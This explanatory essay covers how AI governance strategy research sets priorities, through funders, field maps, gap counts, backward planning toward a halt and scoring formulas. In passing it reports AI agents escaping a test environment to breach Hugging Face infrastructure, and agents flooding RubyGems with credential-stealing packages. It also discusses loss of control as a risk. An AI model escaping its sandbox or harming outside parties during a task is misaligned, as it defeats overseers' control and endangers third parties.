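# Setting Priorities in AI Governance Research, and What Unpublished Strategy Work Does to the Field

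## What AI governance strategy research is and who uses it

AI governance strategy research is the study of which problems in governing artificial intelligence matter most, and which responses to them deserve money, people and political effort. AI governance means the norms, policies, laws, institutions and decision processes that shape how people develop and use AI, including both a company's rules for releasing a model and an act of parliament. Much of the published strategy work comes from people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and it concentrates on catastrophic risks. Foundations use strategy research to choose grants, governments use it to choose policies, and researchers use it to choose what to study.

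A foundation with $2 million might have to choose among three proposals. One group wants to draft and promote a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. Another wants to do preparatory work for an international agreement on advanced AI. A third wants to run a fellowship that trains people for jobs in government and think tanks. The $2 million figure is realistic, since Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum for AI policy work, and $2.5 million to GovAI, a research institute, for general support.

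To choose among the proposals, the foundation first has to know what outcome it wants. It then has to ask whether a reporting law would make that outcome more likely, whether governments would sign any agreement worth having, whether the field is short of trained people or of good ideas for them to work on, and how the options affect one another. Muehlhauser (2023) faced a real version of this choice as the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking. His *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* includes incident reporting but no new multilateral agreements. He thought the world needed global regulation, but he had seen no proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective, and he guessed that it would be better for the United States to act first and then persuade other influential countries. If he was right, the first two proposals barely compete, since a national law would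 be an early step towards the agreement.

### From values to action

In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson sorted such questions by how directly they bear on action. They were writing for Convergence, a new organisation that studied strategy for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). Values research is about what is worth wanting. Strategy research is "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". Tactics research is about how to carry out a strategy that someone has already chosen, and implementation means carrying it out. Informing research, which is about what the world is like, and improvement research, which is about improving the methods, contribute to every level.

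A foundation's values affect which policies it wants. One that worries mainly about discrimination or fraud will want a reporting law with a low threshold and a long list of everyday harms, but most of those reports will be of little use to a foundation that worries mainly about catastrophe. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is in the second group, and its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance ruled out work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. People with different values can still share a goal. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser defined "transformative AI" as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. He was willing to fund people with no interest in it, so long as their work had a decent chance of improving how it turns out.

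Suppose the foundation's goal is to lower the risk of catastrophe. The strategic question is which proposal would lower it most, and the direction of a proposal's effect is uncertain as well as its size. Muehlhauser asked in 2020 whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards. Uncertainty about whether an intervention would help or harm is called sign uncertainty. The worry seems weaker for a reporting duty than for, say, a licensing regime, because reporting costs developers less, but a strategist would still want to check.

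For the fellowship, the strategic question is mostly about timing. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) guessed that a "crunch time" for the most important AI decisions, if one came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. A fellow who starts now may need a decade to reach a post with real authority. Reaching one that late is fine if crunch time begins in 2045 but close to useless if it has already begun.

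Once the foundation has settled on, say, the reporting law, tactics researchers work out what counts as an incident, who must report it, and to whom. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the European regulator. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains why it is unclear whether OpenAI had to. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but its definition of the term dates from a draft that covered only finished AI systems, before legislators added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers death and serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.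 Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face case, and if "property" means physical objects, the break-in falls outside the definition. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts.

California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if the theft causes death or bodily injury. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a list of observable events that developers would report whether or not harm followed. Defining those events well may take a while. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after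 it passed.

Someone also has to do informing research, which means finding out what has happened. The Institute for Law & AI mentions two more cases from 2026. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and in June an Australian government health portal was breached. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. A drafter can check each candidate definition against cases like these to see what it would miss. The other two proposals also have factual gaps, such as what inspectors could verify inside another country's data centres, or where graduates of earlier fellowships now work.

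Implementation would mean lobbying for the bill, convening the diplomats or recruiting the fellows. Rozendal and colleagues stress that tactics depend on strategy, but they also grant that the boundary is gradual. Strategy plausibly depends on tactics too. If tactical research finds that nobody can write a workable definition of an incident, the foundation should reconsider its strategy.

### Goals, theories of victory and strategic clarity

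Most of the arguments in strategy research are about goals that fall between "reduce catastrophic risk" and "amend section 22757.11 of California's code". Rethink Priorities, a think tank that surveyed people in the field in late 2022, called these intermediate goals. They are more specific than a high-level goal such as reducing the risk of AI accidents, but less specific than a particular intervention. Its example from global health was "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines". In the foundation's case, an intermediate goal would be that regulators learn promptly of serious AI incidents, which could be pursued through, for example, a statute or voluntary agreements with companies.

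A theory of victory is a high-level account of how humanity could plausibly get through the development of advanced AI with lasting good outcomes. One candidate became prominent in September 2026, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead four of the main AI companies, agreed to "pace the frontier", as the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Thread 451* noted. A theory of victory based on this agreement might be that the leading companies slow down together, safety researchers use the extra time, and governments make the arrangement binding before a company outside it catches up. Anyone who believes this has more reason to favour the international proposal, because the slowdown would achieve much less if a fifth company, in another country, did not join it. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on the judgement of a few hundred officials during a short critical period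 has more reason to fund the fellowship.

Strategic clarity means knowing well enough which intermediate goals are worth pursuing to act on them. Rozendal and colleagues list what a field with full clarity would know:

- who the relevant actors are
- what actions are available
- how the future might develop from those actions
- which sequences of actions make good plans
- how to rank the plans
- that it has missed no important consideration

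Nobody can really confirm the last item, so clarity comes in degrees. The field had little of it in 2021. Muehlhauser had by then spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other veterans, and found very little consensus on which ones were net-positive, or on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk. He distinguished consensus from clarity, since a funder can be clear enough about a goal to back it even if other experts reject it. In his 2023 list, for example, he was clear enough about incident reporting to recommend it publicly, but warned that any of his ideas could turn out to be net-negative on further analysis. There has been more to act on since then, including laws already in force, but the field still has too little clarity. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, which closed in January 2026, listed better strategic clarity as a purpose of the research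 it would fund.

### Who sets priorities

Funders decide which subjects get money, which organisations grow and on what terms. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, gives estimates for the main funders. These estimates cover AI safety as a whole, with no separate figure for governance.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
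| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |

These numbers are rough because some money appears in more than one row and the Longview figure for 2026 comes from doubling half a year's growth. Coefficient Giving's own count for 2025 is lower. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. On either count, Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected total, so its staff's view of strategy matters a great deal to everyone else.

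Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures, but it attributed its change of name to a growing number of other donors, who gave over $200 million through it in 2025. It doesn't have to choose only one of the three proposals. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen divide its work into visibility (which would include incident reporting), safeguards (which include research on international institutions) and capacity (which includes fellowships), so in practice it has to decide how much to put into each. When it closed its call for AI governance proposals, it moved staff towards finding gaps themselves, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Grants move faster as a result, and a small number of grantmakers make more of the strategic judgements.

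More donors may be coming. After Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that the company's seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. It is unclear how much will reach AI governance, since the same donors are also hearing from charities for global health and animal welfare. Chen (2026) points out in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of the field's funding already depends on the fortunes of AI companies, and asks how likely those companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years.

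Research institutes decide which questions to study, whom to train and what to release. Their freedom to do so depends partly on the type of funding. General support lets an institute set its own agenda, while a project grant or a commission fixes it in advance, as when Open Philanthropy commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey. AI companies decide which tests to run and what to disclose, and where the law is vague, they decide in practice whether an incident must be reported. Governments decide what is compulsory. In California, for instance, an executive order has directed state agencies to recommend a new definition of the incidents that developers must report.

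Individual researchers choose their own topics and careers, often with little information to guide them. In 2021, Muehlhauser advised giving extra weight to learning, skills and credibility while the strategy remained unclear. Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested getting a general sense of the research landscape rather than searching for the single most neglected, highest-leverage problem.

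### Who can read the work

All of these people rely on analysis that outsiders can see only in part, for reasons that range from fear that the information itself could do harm to drafts that nobody finished. Access comes in grades:

- Public. Anyone can read the reasoning and dispute it, as readers did in the comments under Rozendal and colleagues' article.
- Public summary only. Anyone can read the conclusions. Muehlhauser published his 12 ideas with little of his reasoning, and said that they had received far more scrutiny than the post presented.
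- Available on request. Rethink Priorities put a summary of its survey results in a folder and asked readers to apply for access. It expected to approve every request, and to hold readers to a policy on sharing.
- Circulated among colleagues. One commenter on the 2019 article had heard of a "fair bit" of strategy discussion in private Google Docs among people at OpenAI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford.
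- Given to one official, or a very few. In 1991 Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their findings on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publishing them. As Muehlhauser recounts, the senators introduced legislation later that year, which Carter helped to draft.
- Held by an employer. Coefficient Giving has a team that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Coefficient Giving has announced the team's task without setting out its conclusions.

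The evidence that strategists need also varies in how widely it is shared. Under SB 53, California's emergency office receives the incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, while the public gets aggregated information once a year. A document's audience can also change over time. Chen wrote his questions for a strategy summit in October 2026, collected comments from about five people, and posted the document with their comments on a public forum in late November.

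## Finding candidate problems and interventions

The foundation with $2 million had three proposals because three groups had applied. The best use of the money may not have been among them, and comparing the three more carefully wouldn't have found it. Strategy researchers look for candidates in three main ways. They map the field, count existing work to find where there is little of it, or pick an outcome they want and work backwards to what someone would have to do now. Each method tends to miss different things, so a serious attempt would probably use more than one.

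### Mapping the field

A map sorts problems and interventions under headings, so that a reader can see what there is to choose from. An early one for this field was Dafoe's *AI Governance*, a research agenda that the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2018. Dafoe divided the subject into three clusters:

- the technical landscape: what AI systems could do, what inputs they need and what limits them
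- AI politics: how firms, governments, publics and researchers deal with one another
- ideal governance: what institutions people would want if they could choose

These clusters prompt some useful questions about the foundation's reporting law, such as what incidents the next models could cause, whether companies would comply, and what a regulator should do with a report. But drafting the law doesn't clearly fit in any of the clusters. Dafoe's later slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), have a fourth heading, policy, for turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions".

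AI governance research has grown since 2018, when Dafoe could still write that scholars had paid negligible attention to the AI revolution. By 2023 there was enough of it for the Institute for Law & AI to publish *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that sorts the research into three lines of work. Problem-clarifying work studies what determines how hard the problem is, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive, who will build it, and what the public thinks of the builders. Option-identifying work lists the actors who could do something, the levers each has, and how others could influence them. Prescriptive work argues for priorities and particular policies.

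The middle category is probably the most useful for finding interventions, because it separates the actor, the lever and the pathway, which proposals usually combine. In the foundation's case, the actor is a legislature, the lever is a statutory duty to report, and the pathway is whatever gives a small advocacy group some influence over the legislature. A funder can then vary one part at a time. For example, an insurer could also impose a reporting duty, or a cloud provider could include one in its terms of service.

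The review includes work on today's AI systems and on other technologies if it holds lessons for governing advanced AI. Its section on technical paths to advanced AI has ten entries, including simulating a human brain and merging human with digital cognition. The review notes that one of the ten, scaling up existing methods, has had most of the recent attention, but it doesn't rank its findings, so readers need another source to learn which paths matter.

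The review is also incomplete. The author estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the research on many of its questions, partly because so much key work is unpublished. Where the review lists an issue without any sources, the author suggests that there may be a gap in the literature. That is reasonable, but since the review misses so much unpublished work, someone may also have written the analysis and shared it only privately.

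Convergence Analysis, the organisation for which Rozendal and colleagues had defined strategy research, published two maps of a different kind in 2020. One divides strategy research itself into four components: mapping the space of interventions and consequences, constructing strategies by combining and sequencing interventions, modelling what each strategy would cause, and prioritising between strategies. The post is unusual in giving steps for the first component. Researchers begin by asking what people already do about the problem and about similar problems. They then look for options that lie between the known ones, beyond them, or in a different direction.

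These prompts are easy to apply. The regulators of two countries could share the reports they receive, which falls between a national reporting law and an international agreement. A law could go beyond reporting and let the regulator send in investigators after an incident. The foundation could also take a different direction and pay for security engineers at small companies that AI agents might attack. Not all of these are good ideas, but none was among the three proposals.

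Constructing strategies comes before modelling because interventions affect one another. In the post's biosecurity example, funding PhDs, recruiting senior researchers and connecting experts with policymakers might achieve more together than separately, and the order matters. A map that lists interventions one by one doesn't show these interactions. The foundation's fellowship, for example, might look weak on its own but strong as a source of staff for the office that will read the incident reports.

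The other map is a collection of "crucial questions", whose answers could greatly change what people think is worth doing. Convergence Analysis wrote it for longtermists, people who give great weight to effects on the far future. It breaks each large question into smaller ones. For instance, "How much should longtermists prioritise AI?" leads to how high the existential risk from AI is, which leads to how hard AI safety is. The collection also covers nuclear war, pandemics, nanotechnology and totalitarianism, so readers can use it to compare causes, which they can't do with a map of AI governance alone. But it has little detail on AI governance, which gets a single entry on how important the work is and which types matter most.

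Convergence Analysis mostly left moral questions off its list, and it excluded points that practically all longtermists agree on. It looked for questions where disagreement leads people to different strategies, or which some people seemed not to have noticed. This approach is sensible for explaining why people disagree, but less so for finding mistakes, because a false belief that the whole community shared would be hard to spot in the list.

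Maps of interventions have lagged behind maps of problems. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) found that existing frameworks for reducing AI risk had gaps and used inconsistent terms. They put together a taxonomy, which they call preliminary. In the web version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks readers to suggest frameworks the researchers missed.

Maps typically fail by looking complete when they aren't. In the comments under the 2020 post on the four components, one of its authors warned that mapping part of a space is quite easy, which leads people to overestimate how much of it they have mapped. A neat set of headings probably makes the problem worse. People fill in the headings they have, and an option that fits under none of them, as drafting laws fit in none of the 2018 clusters, can go unnoticed for a while.

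### Counting gaps

A researcher can also choose a body of documents, sort them by topic and look for topics with few documents. This method produces counts that others can check, and it depends less on one person's sense of the field.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues did this for research papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They kept the papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "oversight", and had a language model confirm that each was about safety or reliability. A model then sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories. In a separate keyword search, they looked for high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance and misinformation.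 They split credit for papers from several institutions according to each institution's share of the authors.

About 6% of the academic papers and 4% of the corporate ones touched on the high-risk topics. After adjustment for shared authorship, the companies produced nine papers on medical settings, eight on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. None of the behavioural papers covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. The companies concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks that appear once people use the products.

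The conclusion may well be right, but the count supports it only loosely. The search terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so an abstract about diagnosing patients would be missed if it used none of them. Each paper could go into only one of the eight categories, and several papers on sycophancy and persuasion were classified as alignment, which made it look as if there were fewer papers on risks after release than there were. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted those papers separately. They also noticed that their database had no citations for one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions. Its 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters. They don't report how often human readers agreed with the model's classifications.

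A larger problem is that Strauss and colleagues counted publications. They cite reports that companies keep more of their findings internal, and Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. If a company studies how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers and releases nothing, the count shows a gap in research when the actual gap is in disclosure. More grants for academics would help with a research gap, but a disclosure gap calls for the access to company data that Strauss and colleagues recommend. Also, they use "governance research" to mean technical and applied work on safety and reliability at 11 institutions, so a funder can't use the count to learn what think tanks have neglected.

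*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) counted policy documents instead. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI-related laws, regulations and standards run by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. After five language models and six human reviewers classified the same six documents, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify over 950 documents by the risks and sectors they covered. The most covered risks were "governance failure", security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare and rights, risks from many AI agents interacting, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Public administration, scientific research and national security were the most covered sectors, while hotels, restaurants and similar services were among the least covered. CSET's update,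 also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covered more than 1,000 documents.

A test on six documents gives at most six chances to see how a model handles any one risk, and far fewer if most of the documents don't mention it. One of the headline results, on "governance failure", turned out to be unreliable. The category is supposed to mean that the arrangements for governing AI might themselves fail, so a document that merely sets up an oversight board shouldn't count. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* states that the model didn't understand the category well enough for the result to be usable, and warns that the model tends to overstate coverage wherever a document uses the language of governance. The Initiative is still working on a systematic validation and asks readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

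Even if the classifications were perfect, low coverage wouldn't show that a topic deserved more attention. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tried to add the missing information about importance. They compared the coverage of 14 sectors in 684 US federal documents from AGORA with ratings from 272 experts, who had scored each sector's vulnerability to each of 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5.

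For their basic measure, they convert a sector's vulnerability rating v for a risk to a scale from 0 to 1, using (v − 1)/4, and subtract the share of the documents about that risk that also mention the sector. For example, finance is rated 5 ("extremely vulnerable") for fraud, which becomes 1. Only 20% of the documents that cover fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. To get one score for each sector, they square its 24 gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight.

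A second version also accounts for how detailed the coverage is. It replaces the share with √(share × depth), where depth is the proportion of mentions that are detailed, rescaled so it never falls below 0.1. If half the documents on a risk mention a sector but none goes into detail, the coverage value drops from 0.5 to √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.22. In this version, finance and health care have the largest gaps.

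For a sector with the top rating to have a gap of zero, every document about fraud would have to mention finance, which nobody would want. Hung and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank sectors, and stress that a high score doesn't show that regulation has failed. Finance and health care are in fact among the most heavily regulated parts of the economy. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that never mention AI, so a lending law that covers both a bank's loan officers and its software usually isn't counted. The archive does include bills that never passed, which count as much as statutes.

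Finance appears in 93 of the 684 documents, while hotels, restaurants and other services appear in 33. By count alone, hotels and restaurants would look more neglected than finance, which would be an even stranger result. Finance looks like the bigger problem because of the experts' ratings of vulnerability, so the conclusion depends less on the count than it seems to and is subject to the usual difficulties of expert surveys.

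A topic can have little coverage because it is unimportant, older laws deal with it, it is new, or nobody knows how to write a workable rule for it. Some of the national security documents may also be secret. So a gap is a reason to look further, and it becomes much better evidence when independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Risks from interacting agents appear in only 9 of the 684 documents, and only 1 covers them in any detail. The documents run to January 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems. Together, the gap and the incident would give a funder a decent reason to put the topic on the list, though the funder would still have to ask whether anyone could do something useful about it.

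### Working backwards from a good outcome

Researchers who work backwards start with an outcome they want and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. They ask the same question about each answer until they reach something a person or organisation could start this year. Each candidate found this way therefore comes with a reason to pursue it, which candidates from a map or a count often lack.

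Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, arrived at about 400 research questions in roughly this way, although they don't use the term. They are on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that began moving from technical research towards policy in 2023. They start with four outcomes to avoid: loss of control over AI systems, catastrophic misuse, war between great powers, and the world getting locked into bad values or a stable dictatorship. They then describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and rate how much of each risk would remain under each response.

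| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
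| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements of how risky each scenario would be once under way, and they don't include the chance of reaching it. "Difficult to implement" appears separately, as a drawback of the Halt, so a reader who compares only the risk columns will overrate the Halt as a goal. A 20% chance of a low-risk outcome may or may not be better than an 80% chance of making a bad outcome slightly safer.

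Barnett and Scher choose the Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades. They didn't think there was enough political will for one in 2025, so their immediate aim is the Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt if governments decide to. From there the reasoning runs backwards. A halt that lasts would need, among other things:

- governments that understand the danger well enough to take part
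- an emergency plan, so that they know what to do when something goes wrong
- knowledge of where the specialised chips are
- a way to check what those chips are doing
- security strong enough that nobody can carry on with stolen model weights or leaked algorithms

The agenda attaches research questions to each of these. A funder could take one of them further. To check what chips in another country are doing, inspectors would need either access to the data centres or monitoring devices that they trust. The host government would also have to accept the devices, and it won't if they could leak commercial or military secrets. Before anyone can negotiate over a device, somebody has to build one and let engineers from both sides try to break it. A foundation with $2 million could pay a small team this year to build a prototype and test it in a friendly data centre.

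All three of the foundation's original proposals have a place in this chain. The incident-reporting law would help governments learn that something had gone wrong. The preparatory work for an international agreement becomes more specific, since negotiators need a working device before a draft treaty. The fellowship could supply officials to run the emergency plan. Better protection for the algorithms that let a developer train a powerful model with fewer chips is also a candidate, though no applicant had proposed it, because chip monitoring will catch less and less if those algorithms leak.

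A chain is useful only if the outcome at its end is worth pursuing. Barnett and Scher believe that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon, and they refer readers elsewhere for the argument. Someone who thinks alignment is likely to be manageable will see little point in a moratorium that delays medical advances by 20 years. Barnett and Scher reply that an Off Switch would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. That seems right for some of its parts, such as security for model weights, but it is a weaker argument for the systems needed to run a worldwide ban. They also grant that governments could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, but expect careful design and multilateral enforcement to limit the danger.

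The Halt they describe also lacks the last step of a theory of victory. They call it "not a complete strategy" and largely leave open how AI development would resume. Delaying development could still be the right thing to do, but its value depends on what people would do with the extra time.

People who work backwards also tend to mistake one route for the only route. Chip monitoring looks necessary for a halt because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips. If training needed far fewer, monitoring would no longer be enough, and if developers agreed to stop for other reasons, it might matter less. Barnett and Scher allow for this with a starred question about what levers exist other than chips and security. A plan with many plausible steps is also usually less likely to work than it seems. If it needs five independent things to go right and each has a 70% chance, the plan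 has a 17% chance. In practice the conditions are correlated, since governments frightened enough to agree to a halt would probably also pay for inspectors, so the true figure could be a good deal higher.

### Testing candidates against scenarios

One defence against these errors is scenario planning. Researchers pick a few uncertain developments that would change what works, combine them into distinct scenarios and ask how each candidate would fare, without trying to predict which scenario will happen. An intervention that helps in most scenarios is a safer choice than one that depends on a single scenario.

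Barnett and Scher do something like this for their most important questions, marking the scenarios in which each would help. Designing the Off Switch bears on the Halt and the US National Project. Emergency planning bears on all four scenarios, as do forecasting model capabilities and building a shared understanding of the risks among different actors. A foundation unsure about the Halt could fund work in those three areas and expect some benefit in any scenario. However, this test favours work that is mildly useful in every scenario over work that is decisive in one, which is a mistake if that one is much more likely than the others.

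Scenarios can also go out of date. Barnett and Scher described Light-Touch as similar to the world of May 2025. Since then, the EU and California have introduced reporting duties, and an agreement to pace the frontier was reached in September 2026. The agreement falls short of a halt enforced by governments, but it suggests that getting companies to take part, which looked like one of the harder conditions in 2025, is now less hopeless, at least while the agreement lasts.

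In a tabletop exercise, players take roles in a scenario, such as a company, two governments and a regulator. A facilitator tells them what has happened, they decide what to do, and the facilitator works out the consequences and moves the scenario forward in time. *Advanced AI Governance* lists wargames, which are closely related, among the ways of clarifying the problem, alongside theory, abstract models and historical cases.

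A team testing the reporting law could start from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The company tells the European regulator, as OpenAI did, and the facilitator adds that the agents are still running on rented computers in a third country. The players then have to work out who can order those computers switched off, and whether the European regulator would pass the report on and is legally free to do so. If nobody at the table has the authority, the players have found a missing condition, and perhaps a better intervention than the one they came to test. Because players have to act on their turn, they can't skip such a step as a written plan can.

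An exercise can't show how likely anything is. The players are guessing how a minister would behave, and if they come from the same few think tanks, they will probably make similar guesses. The facilitator decides which actions succeed. A written scenario with dates, such as *AI 2027* (2025), has the advantage that people can later check it against events.

### Strategy research without data

A broader objection to much of this work is that people are reasoning about governments they have never worked in and AI systems whose use they can't observe, and that such abstract strategy produces plans that are tidy but wrong. The incident-reporting example partly supports this objection. The problems with requiring companies to report serious incidents are hard to see without detailed knowledge. It took a close reading of the EU AI Act to find the gap in its definition, and only someone who has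 worked for a regulator is likely to know whether anybody would have time to read the reports.

Strauss and colleagues emphasize how little data outside researchers have. AI companies hold the records of how people use their models, the internal incident reports and the results of their own tests. Outside researchers have incidents that reach the press and a few sets of chat logs that are old or heavily aggregated. Strauss and colleagues think that a philosophy of existential risk has helped to draw research away from problems in deployed products and towards speculative dangers. They want companies to give researchers tiered access to usage data, so that governance research can "escape speculative theory". However, their counts of papers don't show that philosophy caused the shift, because the counts fit equally well with commercial incentives, which they also blame.

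In 2020, a reader of a Convergence Analysis post raised a milder version of the objection. The reader suspected that the hard work would be in modelling causality and asked whether the writers had done any. One of them replied that modelling might well be the hardest step, but he thought some of the biggest successes of effective altruism had come from mapping, that is, from noticing that things like AI safety, or famine after a nuclear war, were worth considering at all. He added that a model often goes wrong because it leaves out a consideration nobody thought of, which better data about the factors already in the model wouldn't fix.

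This is a good reply, but only up to a point. Nobody could have found the problem of AI safety in 2000 by analysing usage logs, and there are no data on worldwide moratoriums on AI because there has never been one. But the author said that the successes he had in mind were mostly overlooked consequences rather than interventions, and the reply is much weaker for interventions. A person can notice that a worldwide famine is possible with imagination and some science, but has to be familiar with a particular agency to know whether it would enforce a particular rule. The objection has probably become stronger as AI governance has moved from asking whether there is a problem to amending statutes.

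Some of the missing knowledge comes from exploratory research, which isn't aimed at a particular strategic conclusion. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an introduction to the field, distinguishes it from research that feeds a known strategic question. Estimating how much computing the human brain does feeds a known question, because it helps predict when transformative AI will arrive. Studying China's industrial policy is exploratory, because it will probably help with several important questions but nobody can say beforehand which ones. A funder who requires researchers to name the decision each project will inform will tend to reject exploratory work, and may end up with strategists who have never closely studied the countries their plans involve.

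Barnett and Scher handle the problem by marking some of their questions as best suited to people inside the US government, others as best suited to AI developers, and a further group as too abstract to be projects yet. They write that even many of the more concrete questions are a step or two short of a well-defined project. A funder can use these labels to see where an outside think tank is likely to struggle. For the chip-monitoring prototype, the foundation could hire the engineers itself, but it would want a former export-control official and someone who has run a data centre to review the plan before it paid for anything.

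## Comparing candidates under uncertainty

The foundation now has more candidates than it can fund. Besides the reporting law, the preparatory work for an international agreement and the fellowship, its list includes a chip-monitoring prototype and better protection for AI companies' algorithms. The candidate that addresses the most important problem may not be the best choice, because that problem may already have plenty of funding, or there may be little that anyone can do about it.

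### The three-factor formula

Effective altruists usually deal with this by considering importance, tractability and neglectedness together. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, turns the three factors into ratios:

- Importance, or scale: good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability, or solvability: percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
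- Neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves good done ÷ extra dollar, which is what a funder wants to know.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that solving a problem completely would produce 1,000 units of benefit, or 10 units for each 1% solved. Doubling the resources would solve 5% of the problem, or 0.05% for each 1% increase. The field spends $20 million a year, so an extra $1 million is a 5% increase and would produce 10 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.5 units of benefit. If the field already spent $200 million and the first two ratios stayed the same, the extra $1 million would produce only 0.25 units.

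The formula is true by definition if all three ratios describe the same extra dollar. In practice, people estimate tractability by asking what doubling the effort would achieve, and they estimate neglectedness from total current spending. *Evaluation Frameworks* points out that the result is a proxy for the marginal impact of the money, and it can be a poor one.

80,000 Hours' scoring method is coarse. It scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where 2 points stand for a factor of ten, and adds the scores. If two problems differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident about which is more pressing. It treats a difference of 3 points, a factor of about 32, as nearer to a close call. Gaps large enough for that confidence may well exist between AI governance and some other causes, but they seem much less likely between a reporting law and a fellowship, so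 the scores won't help much with the foundation's choice.

The scores also depend on where people draw the boundaries of a problem. 80,000 Hours notes that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to score higher than a broad one, such as global health. By the same logic, "tracking frontier AI chips" will probably score higher than "international AI governance", even if chips are the main reason for working on the broader problem.

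### Where the formula fails for governance

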